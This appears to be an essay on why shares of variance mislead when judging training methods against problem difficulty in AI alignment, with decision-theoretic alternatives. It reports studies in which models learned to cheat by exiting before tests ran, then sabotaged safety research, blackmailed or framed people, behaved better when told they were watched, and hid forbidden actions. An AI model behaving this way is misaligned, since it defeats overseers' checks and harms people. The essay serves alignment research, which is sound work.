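Without extra training, GPT-4o gives no misaligned answers under this instruction. Its rate of misaligned answers rises by 22.3 points as insecure code goes from none to 20% of the mixture, but by only 2.7 more between 20% and 90%. A researcher who compared only the two mixtures in the table would conclude that the amount of insecure code hardly matters for GPT-4o. Without the formatting instruction, the rate stays below 0.4% in every mixture up to 90%. Any share of variance calculated from these results would depend on the researcher's choice of mixtures, models and questions.

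### Two curves for reward hacking

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published an Anthropic study of reward hacking in the company's own training environments. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with loopholes. For example, a program could pass by exiting before any tests ran. Models that learned to cheat this way also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026).

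The team then changed the training instructions to include a line calling cheating acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not follow. Dubiński and colleagues report that this technique, called inoculation prompting, cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in tests that left the line out.

Two response curves, each with two points, can represent the result. Wider misbehaviour is scaled so that models that never learn to cheat score 0 and models that learn to cheat without permission score 100.

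| | Model never learns to cheat | Model learns to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions do not permit cheating** | 0 | 100 |
| **Instructions permit cheating** | 0 (assumed) | 10–25 |

The first curve is steep and the second is nearly flat. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models pick up a link between cheating and bad character during pretraining, when they learn to predict text, and that permission to cheat interrupts this link. If they are right, pretraining had already determined how the model would respond to each instruction before the developers wrote one. The developers then chose between the curves by adding a line of text. They could also have closed the loopholes, so both causes in this table are methods.

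A share calculated from the table would change if developers changed their habits. Suppose models always exploit loopholes, and the figure in the bottom right corner is 20. If half of training runs have loopholes and half permit cheating, the wording of the instructions accounts for 24% of the variance in misbehaviour. If developers close the loopholes in 90% of runs, the wording accounts for only 3%, even though permission still removes 80 of the 100 points whenever a model cheats.

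Jose and Stastny found the same pattern in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and repeated each version of the training five times. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. Models that had permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

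They also tried teaching Llama this message before the training by reward, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model then described cheating favourably, even when someone argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than without the documents. Part of the increase was present before it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it. A message that protects a model when it appears in the instructions can therefore do harm when the model is trained on it earlier in another form.

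Another experiment created a new link by using about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Neither training on these documents alone nor learning to cheat alone made the model much more likely to reason this way, but doing both did. Because the change depended on the combination, nobody can say how much of it came from the documents and how much from the cheating, just as Lewontin could not divide a wall between bricks and mortar.

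### The same treatment in different models

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. All four learned to cheat in most settings when the instructions described the loopholes, but the wider misbehaviour appeared inconsistently.

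They also tested six versions of the instructions on the smallest model, Olmo 3 7B, ranging from one that asked it to cheat to one that asked it not to. Permission to cheat had no clear benefit, and on two of the tests the worst results came from models trained with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence that the technique fails in Olmo, because they ran each version only once and used a training setting they later found may reduce misalignment. But it is still a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's 75–90% applies to every model.

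The strength of the link between cheating and bad character might explain the difference. Golechha and colleagues suggest that weaker open models may not represent cheating as very wrong, so permission would have little to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that permission works less well when the link is very strong. If both are right, inoculation helps most when the link is strong enough to spread misbehaviour but weak enough for an instruction to interrupt. Nobody has yet measured the link in enough models to check this.

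The evidence is clearer that one method can have different effects in different models. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for wrong answers. When they used the same instruction later, the models also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. GPT-4.1 did so 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar test, using a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B.

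Inoculation can also hide misbehaviour. In another of their experiments, a small set of training answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. Inoculation cut this rate to 1% or less in seven of ten models, but the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation prompt was present again. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", sometimes brought the behaviour back. A test without these instructions would have shown the reduction but missed that the behaviour could return.

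Chance accounts for some of the variation too. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B twice with the same recipe and different random settings. In a test where the model could frame a colleague for breaking the law, it did so in 65% of cases after one run and 39% after the other. An analyst with one run per model could easily mistake a 26-point gap for an effect of the model or the method.

### Which training carries over

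A method's benefit can also depend on how closely the test resembles the training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. The model had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases on average. The table shows this rate after different kinds of extra training, along with the amount of training text in tokens (the short chunks that a model processes).

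| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

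The last two kinds of training did equally well on these tests of fictional dilemmas, although one used 28 times as much text. On a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour, training on the advice conversations produced the best overall result, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment.

Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never used blackmail. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

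Small details of a method can greatly change its results. To produce the advice conversations, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft each answer and then rewrite it to fit the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. "Training on advice" could therefore look almost useless or highly effective, depending on a step that a short description might leave out.

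The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training by reward. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the documents interact positively with that later training, but they also describe their methods as stacking, which would fit additive effects. To tell interaction from additive effects, one would need to know how much each kind of training achieves with and without the others.

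Kutasov and colleagues mainly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models in their experiments. They say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale and that other companies may get different results. They also do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote on its behalf, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly, and noted that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the May study, which also found that some training brought little improvement beyond the test it resembled. That study was written to highlight techniques that had worked surprisingly well, so its successes show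 that some methods carry over, but not how often a new method will.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a similar success at OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and reported improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas covered in training. This suggests that the effects of alignment training are not always narrow, but researchers still have to measure how well those effects carry over for each method and kind of situation.

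### Swapping the stages of training

Biologists separate the effects of inheritance and upbringing by giving newborn animals to foster parents, a method called cross-fostering. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did something similar with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its usual instruction set and on the other's, three times for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when the same facts are worded differently.

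To see which stage mattered more, they grouped the resulting models by pretraining and then separately by instruction data. A standard score measures how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other. It is near 0 when the groups overlap heavily and 1 when they are perfectly separate. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The same ordering appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

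Pretraining therefore shaped these biases more than the instruction data did. But 0.104 is close to zero, so the groups overlap a good deal. The two scores measure how well the models separate and are not parts of a total, so adding them together doesn't show that pretraining accounts for 79% of the biases.

The experiment also shows signs of interaction. One measure, on a scale from −1 to 1, was how far a model's prior beliefs sway its judgement of valid arguments. Both models scored close to 0 before fine-tuning. With their original instruction data, OLMo fell to −0.32 and T5 rose to 0.50. After the swap, most versions of OLMo were still negative and most versions of T5 still positive, so the same instruction data tended to push the two models in opposite directions. Across all the biases, changing the instruction data made a small difference to OLMo and hardly any to T5.

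Even without interaction, the share attributed to pretraining would depend on which models the researchers picked, just as the gardener's figures depended on the mix of varieties and soils. Itzhak and colleagues used only two pretrained models in their main experiment, and these differed in design as well as training text. Cognitive biases may also respond to training differently from deception or sabotage.

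The pretrained models were fixed only because pretraining had finished before the experiment began. A company that downloads OLMo has to take its pretraining as given, but pretraining is still a method, like the choice of model family, because the people who built OLMo chose the text and the design. A large share for pretraining would therefore be a reason to intervene earlier, and would not show that the difficulty is fixed by nature.

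*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) treats pretraining as something to improve. Tice and colleagues argue that pretraining shapes a model's values, rather than leaving it neutral until later training, and cite evidence that models tend to revert to what they learned first. They trained models on documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly. According to OpenAI's later summary, models chose the aligned option about 75% of the time after the good examples and about 60% after the bad ones.

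OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether this effect survives later training. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. One learned from 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, one from the same number about badly behaved AI, and one from neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

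On questions close to the documents, the version with good examples ranked first and the version with bad examples ranked last, as expected. On tests of ordinary conversation, good and bad examples mostly led to similar results, though on one benchmark the bad examples led to better behaviour. When the models acted as agents, there was no significant difference on average. The documents would therefore account for a noticeable share of the variance on the tests closest to their content and almost none on the tests furthest from it.

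The constitution documents at Anthropic had a more lasting effect. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so any of these could have caused the difference. Whatever the cause, a figure for what early documents contribute at one company would not apply to the other.

### How far the curves extend

All these experiments used models that people can still test and retrain. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Golechha and colleagues compare their models to the animals that biologists study in place of people. Unlike biologists, who can check their findings in people, alignment researchers cannot yet examine the systems they worry about.

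A curve can look flat because a model lacks some ability. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model the chance to misbehave, but only if it can decode a simple cipher. Golechha and colleagues found that most open models scored 0% because they couldn't read the message, and left the test out of their results. A more capable model could read it, and its score would then depend on how it chose to act. Nobody could have predicted that score from the weaker models' zeros.

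More capable models may also make misbehaviour harder to measure. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one misaligned model it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically, though they are not confident in the result because the samples were small. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to inspect. If models recognise tests or reason silently, measured misbehaviour may fall while actual misbehaviour stays high.

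Researchers can test extrapolation over a limited range. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used, which is evidence that a fix can keep working as models get larger. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so their result is a poor guide to failures that people cannot recognise.

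The objection is therefore right about the numbers. Nobody should expect inoculation to remove 75–90% of misbehaviour in a superintelligence, or the advice conversations to reduce it to 1%. The objection applies equally to alarming results, since a future model may not generalise from cheating to sabotage as some present ones do. The experiments support the weaker conclusion that a training method's effect can depend heavily on the model, its earlier training and the test situation. Anyone who claims that these effects will be additive in more capable systems needs evidence from those systems, or a theory of why the interactions should disappear.

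## Questions that can replace the share question

The experiments on trained models gave developers useful results without anyone having to estimate a share. Each experiment compared one kind of training with another in the same model. People who ask the share question can often learn what they want to know from a similar comparison, but the right comparison depends on what they are trying to decide.

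| Purpose | Question to ask instead |
|---|---|
| Choosing a method | How many failures would it prevent compared with a named alternative, under stated facts? |
| Choosing before anyone knows the facts | How likely must harsh facts be before the safer method is worth its cost? |
| Deciding how much effort to make | How much would extra effort raise the chance of success? |
| Planning for several problem profiles | Which investment helps most, given how likely each profile is? |
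| Assigning blame | What could the developer have done, and what should it have done? |

### Comparing a method with a named alternative

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, rejects the analysis of variance (ANOVA) as a measure of how strong a cause is. He uses the same subtraction that he applies to Holmes's shot:

strength = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

E is the amount of the effect, C₁ is the cause as it actually is, and C₀ is a specified alternative. W is the background conditions, which must be the same in both terms, as in a controlled experiment.

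In the two-by-two example, using the ordinary method instead of the careful one adds 70 failures if the facts are harsh and 10 if they are mild. Under harsh facts, the ordinary method adds 85 failures compared with the ten-year technique imagined earlier, which has 5. All three figures are correct, because a cause's strength in this sense is defined only for a particular alternative and particular circumstances.

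Northcott illustrates the measure with a farmer and some invented plant heights.

| | Expensive fertiliser | Average fertiliser | Cheap fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Genetically modified breed** | 85 | 55 | 25 |
| **Normal breed** | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| **Old breed** | 75 | 45 | 15 |

The farmer now has equal numbers of plants in all nine groups, with an average height of 50. Analysis of variance attributes 36 times as much of the variation to fertiliser as to breed, but which is the better investment also depends on the upgrades available. Suppose the farmer can afford one of two upgrades. Plants without the best fertiliser remain equally divided between the other two fertilisers, and plants not of the best breed remain equally divided between the other two breeds.

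| | Fertiliser upgrade | Gain in average height | Breed upgrade | Gain in average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First offer** | Expensive kind for half the plants | 7.5 | Modified breed for two thirds of the plants | 2.5 |
| **Second offer** | Expensive kind for 40% of the plants | 3 | Modified breed for all the plants | 5 |

The farmer should buy fertiliser in the first case and the new breed in the second, although the variance in the field is the same in both. Shares of variance can therefore be a bad guide to action even when the causes don't interact and their effects simply add up, as they do here.

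Interaction can make the advice worse. In another of Northcott's examples, a farmer with an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant gets a yield of 4. A new greenhouse would raise it to 6 and a new strain would raise it to 8, but the two together would lower it to 2. The farmer can afford only one, so the new strain is the better choice. Yet the old and new strains both average 5 across the two greenhouses, so analysis of variance finds no effect of strain. Northcott concludes that a farmer who relied on it would replace the greenhouse. A more attentive farmer might notice that new greenhouses average less than old ones and mistakenly buy nothing. The averages are misleading because they include the yield of 2, which the farmer could get only by buying both.

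Northcott adds that his measure often needs only two cells of a table, whereas analysis of variance needs them all. A developer who knows that the facts are harsh needs only the 90 and the 20. Those two numbers can still be hard to get, because nobody can observe what the same attempt would have produced with the other method. The best substitute is to train otherwise identical models both ways, several times each.

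### Northcott's quarrel with Lewontin and Sober

Northcott agrees with Lewontin that response curves are a better guide to interventions than shares of variance, but adds that a curve holds only for particular background conditions. He disagrees with the lesson Lewontin drew from the example of bricks and mortar, and with Sober's condition that causes need a common currency before anyone can compare their contributions.

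In *Comparing apples with oranges*, Northcott (2005) imagines calling a small dog on a windy heath. As the dog starts to come back, a gust of wind blows it in the same direction. Nobody can convert a call into units of wind, but we can still ask how far the dog would have moved without the call, and how far without the wind. Comparing two causes therefore doesn't require a common unit, and having one isn't enough. Suppose a larger and a smaller bolt of lightning together set off a chemical reaction that neither could have started alone. We can measure both in units of energy, but the larger bolt is no more responsible for the reaction, because each was equally necessary.

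Northcott thinks the important question is whether at least one cause can produce some of the effect without the other, which he calls separability. When causes aren't separable, we can still compare how much changes in each one alter the effect. Speech requires both a brain and vocal cords, so neither deserves more credit for it, but a major stroke may reduce a person's ability to speak far more than a hoarse voice does.

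Sober concluded that different sciences divide responsibility in different ways, but Northcott thinks the same subtraction works in both physics and biology, and for a single organism as well as a population. For example, if a plant is 85 units high, 30 of those units are due to its having expensive rather than average fertiliser, and 5 are due to its being the modified breed rather than the normal one.

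Sober, however, wanted to divide the whole height. As with the cannonball's flight, the 30 and the 5 measure only differences, so 50 units remain unassigned. Northcott accepts this, and in *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (2012) calls it a mistake to imagine a "fixed pie of causal credit".

### Is the alternative arbitrary?

If the strength of a cause depends on the alternative, an analyst can make a method look important by comparing it with a terrible one, or unimportant by comparing it with a nearly identical one. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, replies that strength is relative to the alternative but objective once you choose the alternative, just as a town's compass bearing is objective once you choose where to stand. He admits that people's interests and values affect the choice of alternative. For example, a historian could compare the sanctions on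 Iraq with weaker sanctions, no sanctions, development aid or military action.

The reply works well for decisions, because the alternatives are the options a person actually has. It works less well for the fixed facts, because nobody can choose milder ones. Northcott also concedes that if it is unclear what the alternative would have led to, the strength of the cause is equally unclear.

Whether the facts or the methods matter more depends on what needs explaining, even though the facts limit what methods can achieve. Northcott makes a similar point about politics. Suppose a government could adopt any of 30 policies, but investors threaten to withdraw their money if it chooses one of the 5 radical ones, and a minister then picks one of the other 25. The threat explains why the policy is conventional rather than radical, and the minister's choice explains why it is this conventional policy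 rather than another. With AI, if careful developers have 20 failures where they hoped for 10, the harsh facts explain the difference. If a company has 90 failures while a careful rival facing the same facts has 20, the company's method explains the gap.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, object to calling any such figure the degree to which one event caused another. Philosophers have proposed many measures of this degree, which give different results, and Baron and colleagues see no good reason to single one out. They recommend using the underlying quantity directly. Developers lose nothing by accepting this objection, since preventing 70 failures is useful whatever the number is called.

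### Choosing before anyone knows the facts

A developer who doesn't know whether the facts are mild or harsh can still choose well. Suppose the careful method has a cost, such as a delay, that the developer considers as bad as 15 failures. If p is the credence in harsh facts, the expected totals are

ordinary method: 20(1 − p) + 90p = 20 + 70p

careful method: 10(1 − p) + 20p + 15 = 25 + 10p

The careful method is better when 60p is greater than 5, or when p is greater than 1 in 12 (about 8%). So someone who thinks harsh facts are unlikely may still have good reason to be careful.

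At even odds, the careful method has an expected total of 30 failures and the ordinary method 55, so the developer should use the careful method. A developer who could learn the facts first would use the ordinary method if they were mild, for a total of 20, and the careful method if they were harsh, for a total of 35. The average is 27.5, so learning the facts first would lower the expected total by 2.5 failures. The next table repeats the calculation for other costs.

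| Cost of the careful method, in failures | When it pays | Value at even odds of learning the facts first, in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always | 0 |
| 15 | If credence in harsh facts exceeds 1 in 12 | 2.5 |
| 40 | If credence in harsh facts exceeds 1 in 2 | 15 |
| 75 | Never | 0 |

If half of developers are careful, the facts' share of the variance in failures is 39% in every row. But learning the facts would prevent 15 failures in one row and none in two others, because information helps a developer only if it could change the decision. A Sobol index doesn't capture this because it measures how much the information would improve a prediction.

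Real tests of how hard alignment is will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the cost is 15, the odds are even and a test is right 80% of the time, whichever facts hold. If it indicates mild facts, there is still a 20% chance that they are harsh. That is above the 1 in 12 threshold for being careful, so the developer should be careful whatever the result, and the test doesn't help with this decision. It helps only if it is right more than 11 times in 12. A test that is right 95% of the time is worth as much as preventing 1 failure.

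The calculation depends on a value judgement about how many failures a delay must prevent to be justified. It also considers only average outcomes. If a failure could mean permanent loss of control, a developer might reasonably choose the careful method even when harsh facts are less likely than 1 in 12. The four failure rates are uncertain in practice, but a developer can repeat the calculation with a range of plausible values. If the careful method is better across that range, more precise estimates would not change the choice.

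### How much effort to make

Effort is harder to plan when nobody knows how much would be enough. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered problems whose difficulty people can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

His model gives each problem a threshold. The problem remains unsolved until total effort reaches the threshold, and then it is completely solved. If we know only that the threshold lies somewhere between x and y, we can spread our credence evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. Then

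chance of success by effort z = log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

If x is 1,000 units of effort and y is 1,000,000, each doubling within that range adds log 2 ÷ log 1,000, or about 10 percentage points.

| Total effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

A fixed amount of extra work therefore achieves less as the total grows. Another 1,000 units add 1.4 percentage points if researchers have already planned 10,000, but only 0.14 if they have planned 100,000.

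Failure also changes the estimate. If researchers spend 10,000 units without success, they have ruled out the easier possibilities, and the chance that the next doubling will succeed rises from 10% to 15%. It rises, even though failure is a sign that the problem is hard, because the model assumes that 1,000,000 units will certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt also considers the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under that assumption, the next doubling is equally likely to succeed however many have failed.

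A second essay by Cotton-Barratt estimates what extra work is worth. When many funders contribute and spending grows steadily, each extra dollar brings a benefit of roughly

p × B ÷ [R × ln(y ÷ z)]

B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt tried a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year and a 50% chance of success before total spending grew a hundredfold. These figures gave about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar spent.

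This formula uses only the logarithm of the hardest plausible difficulty. Suppose one funder thinks alignment might take up to 10 times the work done so far, while another thinks it might take up to 10,000 times as much. Their upper limits differ by a factor of 1,000, but if they agree about everything else, their estimates of what extra work is worth differ only by a factor of 4. If they instead disagree only about whether alignment is solvable within the range, and one gives it a 50% chance while the other gives it 1%, their estimates differ by a factor of 50. Funders may therefore have more reason to argue about whether alignment is possible than about how hard it is.

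The formula also assumes that extra work mainly brings a solution forward. But an alignment solution may be useless if it arrives after someone has built a dangerous system. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) argued that for problems with deadlines, people should give early deadlines more weight than their likelihood and impact alone would justify, because less work will have been done by then. In the example above, an extra 1,000 units of work add ten times as much to the chance of success if the deadline comes after 10,000 units as if it comes after 100,000.

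The logarithmic model fails when people know more about the difficulty than it assumes. If safety always required 50,000 units of routine testing, the first few doublings of effort would achieve nothing. If researchers already knew a slow method that was certain to work after 100,000 units, the chance of success would jump at that point. Cotton-Barratt also treats all effort as interchangeable, which is wrong for the waiting problem described earlier, where extra staff could not shorten a series of experiments.

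The most important exception is when the method matters more than the amount of effort. In Anthropic's experiments, 3 million tokens of advice conversations reduced misbehaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas. A funder who judged by token count would have expected the dilemmas to work much better.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models how a solver chooses between approaches to a problem. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and only valid ones can succeed, quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard. The solver doesn't know how hard the problem is or which approaches are valid, so a failure might mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

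An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the solver. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem has a 50% chance of being easy. In a year of work, a valid approach has an 80% chance of succeeding on an easy problem and a 20% chance on a hard one. If the solver tries one approach for a year and fails, the chance that it is valid falls to 33%. If the solver then tries a second approach for a year and that fails too, the chance that the first is valid rises to 36%, because the second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and a valid approach to a hard problem often fails in its first year.

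Wu finds that a solver who doesn't know how hard a problem is should alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. A solver who knew the difficulty would never go back. If this holds for alignment, a technique that failed once may deserve another trial after its rivals have also failed. However, Wu treats approaches as independent, while alignment techniques often share assumptions and may fail for the same reason.

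Wu also considers an investor who funds an entrepreneur. Both want success as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur pays for new approaches and receives only part of the reward, and so tries too few and spends too long on each. A funder of alignment research might have the same problem with a laboratory that works hard on one favoured technique, and measuring total effort would not reveal it.

### Planning for more than one problem profile

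An organisation with a budget for safety work must decide which problem profiles to prepare for. Carlsmith recommends putting additional resources wherever they would raise our civilisation's competence most in expectation. He distinguishes this from trying to ensure safety under every possible problem profile, which may be very difficult and is "not the best target for marginal resources".

The earlier example with three profiles shows the difference. Suppose that an organisation can afford one of three plans, none of which changes the 96% chance of avoiding failure under the easy profile. The table gives each plan's chance of avoiding failure under the other two profiles, and the overall chance calculated from each of two people's credences. The first keeps the earlier credences of 50%, 30% and 20% in the easy, middling and severe profiles, and the second has credences of 30%, 30% and 40%.

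| Plan | Middling profile | Severe profile | Overall, first person | Overall, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 70% | 20% | 73.0% | 57.8% |
| Concentrate on the middling profile | 95% | 20% | 80.5% | 65.3% |
| Concentrate on the severe profile | 70% | 50% | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| Divide the work | 80% | 40% | 80.0% | 68.8% |

Under Carlsmith's rule, the first person should concentrate on the middling profile and the second on the severe one. Someone who cared only about the worst case would concentrate on the severe profile even if its probability were one in a million.

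Dividing the work is never the best plan in this table, but it is within 1 percentage point of the best for both people. That is a good reason to choose it if they run an organisation together, since by the second person's estimates they would lose 4.5 points by concentrating on the middling profile. One person who could say how much to trust each set of credences could instead average them accordingly and apply Carlsmith's rule. Robust methods are most useful to people who cannot agree on the credences or do not trust their own. How much worse these methods are than the best plan depends on the numbers, and a method that did a little for every profile could be worse than either specialised plan.

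Hard profiles still matter under Carlsmith's rule. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that alignment is extremely hard and objects to strategies that amount to "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". He also names intermediate goals that people could work towards together, including a global pause, much better forecasting of risks and AI systems that help with alignment research. A pause might help under several profiles because it gives researchers time, whichever technique turns out to be necessary. Building AI research assistants is a less robust goal if people could not trust their work under the severe profile.

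### What is left for moral judgement

Northcott limits his measure to physical responsibility, excluding moral and legal responsibility. If a company used the ordinary method under harsh facts, whether it deserves blame for the 70 avoidable failures depends partly on how likely it thought harsh facts were.

Suppose again that the careful method is worth using only if a company should expect it to prevent more than 15 failures. A company that thought harsh facts had a 50% probability should have expected it to prevent 40, so using the ordinary method was careless. A company with good evidence that the probability was only 5% should have expected it to prevent 13, so by this calculation its choice of the ordinary method was reasonable, even though it had the same 90 failures.

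A further question is whether a company deserves more blame when it is unlucky. Two companies that both give harsh facts even odds and both use the ordinary method are equally careless, but one may face mild facts and have 20 failures while the other faces harsh facts and has 90. People disagree about the answer, and better measurements would not settle it.

Baron and colleagues describe a similar conflict in the case of two directors of a bankrupt company. One lost the company a million dollars through mild, common negligence, and the other lost it a hundred thousand through egregious negligence. A court has to decide whether the amount of damage or the severity of the negligence matters more for liability.

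They argue that no single ranking of causes could settle such cases. They adapt a 1950 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no rule for combining several voters' rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on how either compares with a third. The theorem is less of an obstacle if a court can measure damage and negligence on a common scale, because the court can then weight them and add them up. But choosing the weights is a moral judgement, as is agreeing to settle a dispute between two companies by their Shapley shares.

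Counting a delay as equal to 15 failures is also a moral judgement. The company bears the loss from a delay, while other people may suffer from the failures. One could reasonably object that a company has no right to treat the two as equivalent, or to expose people to a serious risk without their consent, even if the chance of harsh facts is below 1 in 12. A company might also say that it did not know the facts were harsh. Whether this excuses it depends on how easily it could have found out, and on whether it avoided finding out because it did not want to slow down.
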